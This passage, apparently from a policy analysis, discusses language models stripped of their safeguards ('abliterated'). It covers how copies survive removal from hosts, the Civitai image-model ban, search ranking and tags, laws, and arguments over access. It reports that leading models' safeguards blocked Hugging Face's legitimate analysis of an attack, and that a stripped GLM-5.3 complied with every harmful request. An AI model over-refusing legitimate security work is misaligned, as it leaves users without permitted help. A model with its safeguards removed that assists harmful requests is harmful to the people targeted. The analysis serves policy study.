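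That average is the wrong evidence here because it counts copies of originals, whereas the 936 were already copies, and people seldom build on compressed files. In most cases, either the original on its producer's page or another redistributor's copy of it probably survived. 10a Labs doesn't say how many of the 936 had such a counterpart.

Some originals may also have lost all their compressed copies when the account disappeared. Without the account's 936 copies, 7,228 compressed copies of 3,471 originals remain, an average of 2.1 each. If copies were scattered among the originals at random, with an average of m each, the share of originals with no copy would be about e^(−m). That share would have risen from 9.5% before the account disappeared (m = 2.35) to 12.5% afterwards (m = 2.08), so about 100 originals would have lost every compressed copy they had. Real copies are not scattered at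 random, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

Most of the models are probably still available somewhere, as 10a Labs claims, but it inferred this rather than observing it. To check, researchers could identify the original behind each of the 936 copies and search Hugging Face and Ollama for what remains. They could also check whether downloads of the remaining copies rose by about the number the missing ones used to get, which would mean adopters had switched.

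A much smaller case gives better evidence that copies survive removal. In November 2026, Hugging Face disabled the five models in which a security researcher had found malware. But a host can remove models only from its own platform, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one copy was still available on Ollama.

### Acting on redistributors

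Since three accounts made about half of the compressed copies, 10a Labs argues that action on a few redistributors would reduce availability more than similar action on producers. A host could close these redistributors' accounts or ask them to stop converting stripped models. To comply with such a request, the largest redistributor might have to turn down some of the conversions people ask it for.

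Closing accounts would hurt other users. One of the three accounts converts models of all kinds, so removing it would also remove over 25,000 other files, many of which people may rely on to run ordinary models at home. Asking the redistributor to leave out stripped models would avoid this, but there is no public record of a host trying it.

New redistributors might also replace the old ones. Something like this may have happened already: an early redistributor described in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* became less active, but stripped models did not become scarce. Monthly releases grew fastest in the second half of 2024, and the account that is now the largest redistributor was active by January 2024, when 10a Labs' data begin.

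Others apparently took over the work, but this is weak evidence that redistributors are easy to replace. Sokhansanj's information about the early redistributor comes from forum threads, and he gives no date for the change, which rules out comparing the months before and after. Interest in stripped models was also growing, which could have hidden the effect of losing one supplier. The early redistributor also seems to have wound down voluntarily, and a successor might be less willing to start if a host had just closed someone's account for doing the same thing.

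### What happened after an image-model ban

The largest documented removal involved image models. In May 2025, payment processors pressured Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, into banning models designed to recreate real people. Users had made sexual images without consent using many of these models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models and that users reposted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

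Civitai had given uploaders a short period before it removed their models, and users who had seen the change coming were already saving copies. Hundreds joined a chat channel to organise the reposting, and some shared software that transferred models to Hugging Face in batches.

About one in ten of the 50,000 deleted models reappeared on one other site. The total share reposted is probably higher, because people were still reposting models when 404 Media published its article and may also have used sites it didn't check. But most of the deleted models may have become unavailable to the public, at least for a time, which would contradict the claim that removal makes no difference.

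The surviving models also became harder to find. Users reposted them under generic names such as "Test model" to avoid attention, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Someone who wanted one had to know about a separate website that matched the old names to the new locations. This probably put off casual users more than determined ones, though 404 Media gives no download figures to confirm this.

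Volunteers might find it harder to save thousands of stripped language models at short notice, because these are usually much larger than image models. But many already have copies on several accounts, and anyone who has the base model can strip it again. The developer of the automated stripping program told NPR that he is working to keep it available in case hosts take down abliterated models.

### Search results and defaults

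A host can also leave stripped models online but make people less likely to come across them. Hugging Face could rank them lower in its search results, and Ollama could stop offering any by default. Default availability seems to matter a great deal to developers who build applications. A security tester who knew which model to use could still get it, so this would hinder legitimate users less than removal would.

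Hugging Face has taken a small step in this direction. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which publishers can add to a model so that people don't encounter violent or sexual content they didn't ask for. Visitors then have to click through a notice. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Model Card Guidelines* notes that this informs visitors but doesn't verify who they are. The tag isn't designed to reduce demand for stripped models, and it may even help someone looking for adult role-play find a suitable model.

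If hosts penalised words such as "uncensored", publishers could choose less informative names, as the Civitai users did. That would hide the models from many adopters, but also from moderators and from researchers, whose surveys mostly find stripped models by searching for those words.

### Refusing fewer harmless requests

Some people might not want a stripped model if ordinary models refused less. In July 2026, after an AI agent broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work, according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. The company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

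Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had stripped GLM 5.2 of its safeguards. If no one had, a security team with a legitimate and urgent task needed a model that refused less, but not one that never refused. Developers could meet that kind of demand themselves.

Sokhansanj suggests letting models reflect the values of different communities or individual users, so that people don't feel driven to use fully uncensored ones. A novelist could then have a model that writes violent scenes but still won't help with fraud. Nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces downloads of stripped models.

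Relaxing the restrictions on developers' own models would have little effect on people who want something that every responsible developer would refuse, and it carries a risk for everyone else. Models already comply with more terrorism-related requests when the user claims to be doing research. Unless developers can tell honest users from dishonest ones, any extra freedom they allow security testers will also be available to criminals.

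### Laws and proposals

In late April 2026, the counterterrorism consortium NCITE held a demonstration of abliterated models for members of the US House of Representatives. Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who attended, said afterwards that people could use such software to "build weapons of mass destruction". No federal bill aimed at stripped models seems to have followed. An executive order of 2 June directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but the framework doesn't cover what other people do to a model afterwards.

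The European Union's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models duties such as documenting the training process. Someone who modifies another developer's model can acquire these duties too. But under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a leading model takes thousands of processors running for weeks, whereas the automated program can strip one in a few minutes, so almost no producers are likely to reach the threshold.

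Lawmakers have gone further on image tools. Transformer reported that Britain had passed a law against distributing tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, but that the law was not yet in force. Such tools have an obvious purpose that a law can describe. A similar ban would be harder to write for stripped language models, which people use for everything from summarising documents to writing malware. China takes a broader approach. According to Sokhansanj, it regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a Chinese alternative to Hugging Face.

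Two other proposals would put duties on companies. One would require developers to try to strip their own models before releasing them and to publish the results. They might then hold back a model that was very capable and easy to strip. That could deprive researchers and small companies of a useful model because of what other people might do with it.

The other proposal is for companies that host stripped models to check who their customers are, especially heavy users. A hosted service is one of the few places where this is possible, since nobody can check who runs a model at home. Checks would work better at the startup that keeps its stripped GLM-5.3 to itself than at the company whose commissioned model anyone can download. They would also deter honest customers who value privacy, such as a patient with an embarrassing question.

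### Arguments over access

Defenders of stripped models say most people who want them have legitimate reasons. The developer of the automated program claims most demand comes from research, but no survey of users supports this, and role-play is much more prominent than research in the labels on stripped models. The case for using them in security work is stronger. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. However, he sees clear risks in giving them away and wants Hugging Face to discuss its hosting policy.

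Some supporters of unrestricted models also appeal to fairness. The program's developer told NPR that if only the powerful have such models, they will keep their power forever. Nvidia makes a related case for open-weight models in general. Its security alliance with 36 other companies, founded after the Hugging Face attack, aims to give defenders AI tools that they can inspect, modify and run themselves. But a company could accept this argument for publishing weights and still oppose removing refusals.

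Critics reply that the benefits are too small for the risk. 何 cites one of them, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, who adds that whoever releases such a model loses control of it. The risk also grows as open-weight models improve. In tests that Anthropic reported in September 2026, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and once stripped, it complied with every harmful request.

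The two sides disagree partly about whether legitimate users need a model with no refusals. Andy Arditi, who led the 2024 research on which abliteration is based, wants researchers to look for a middle course between models that developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions, and suggests studying ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. A model that would test a company's defences but not write ransomware might satisfy many security professionals. It would have to be good enough for them to choose it over the fully stripped models they can already download for free.
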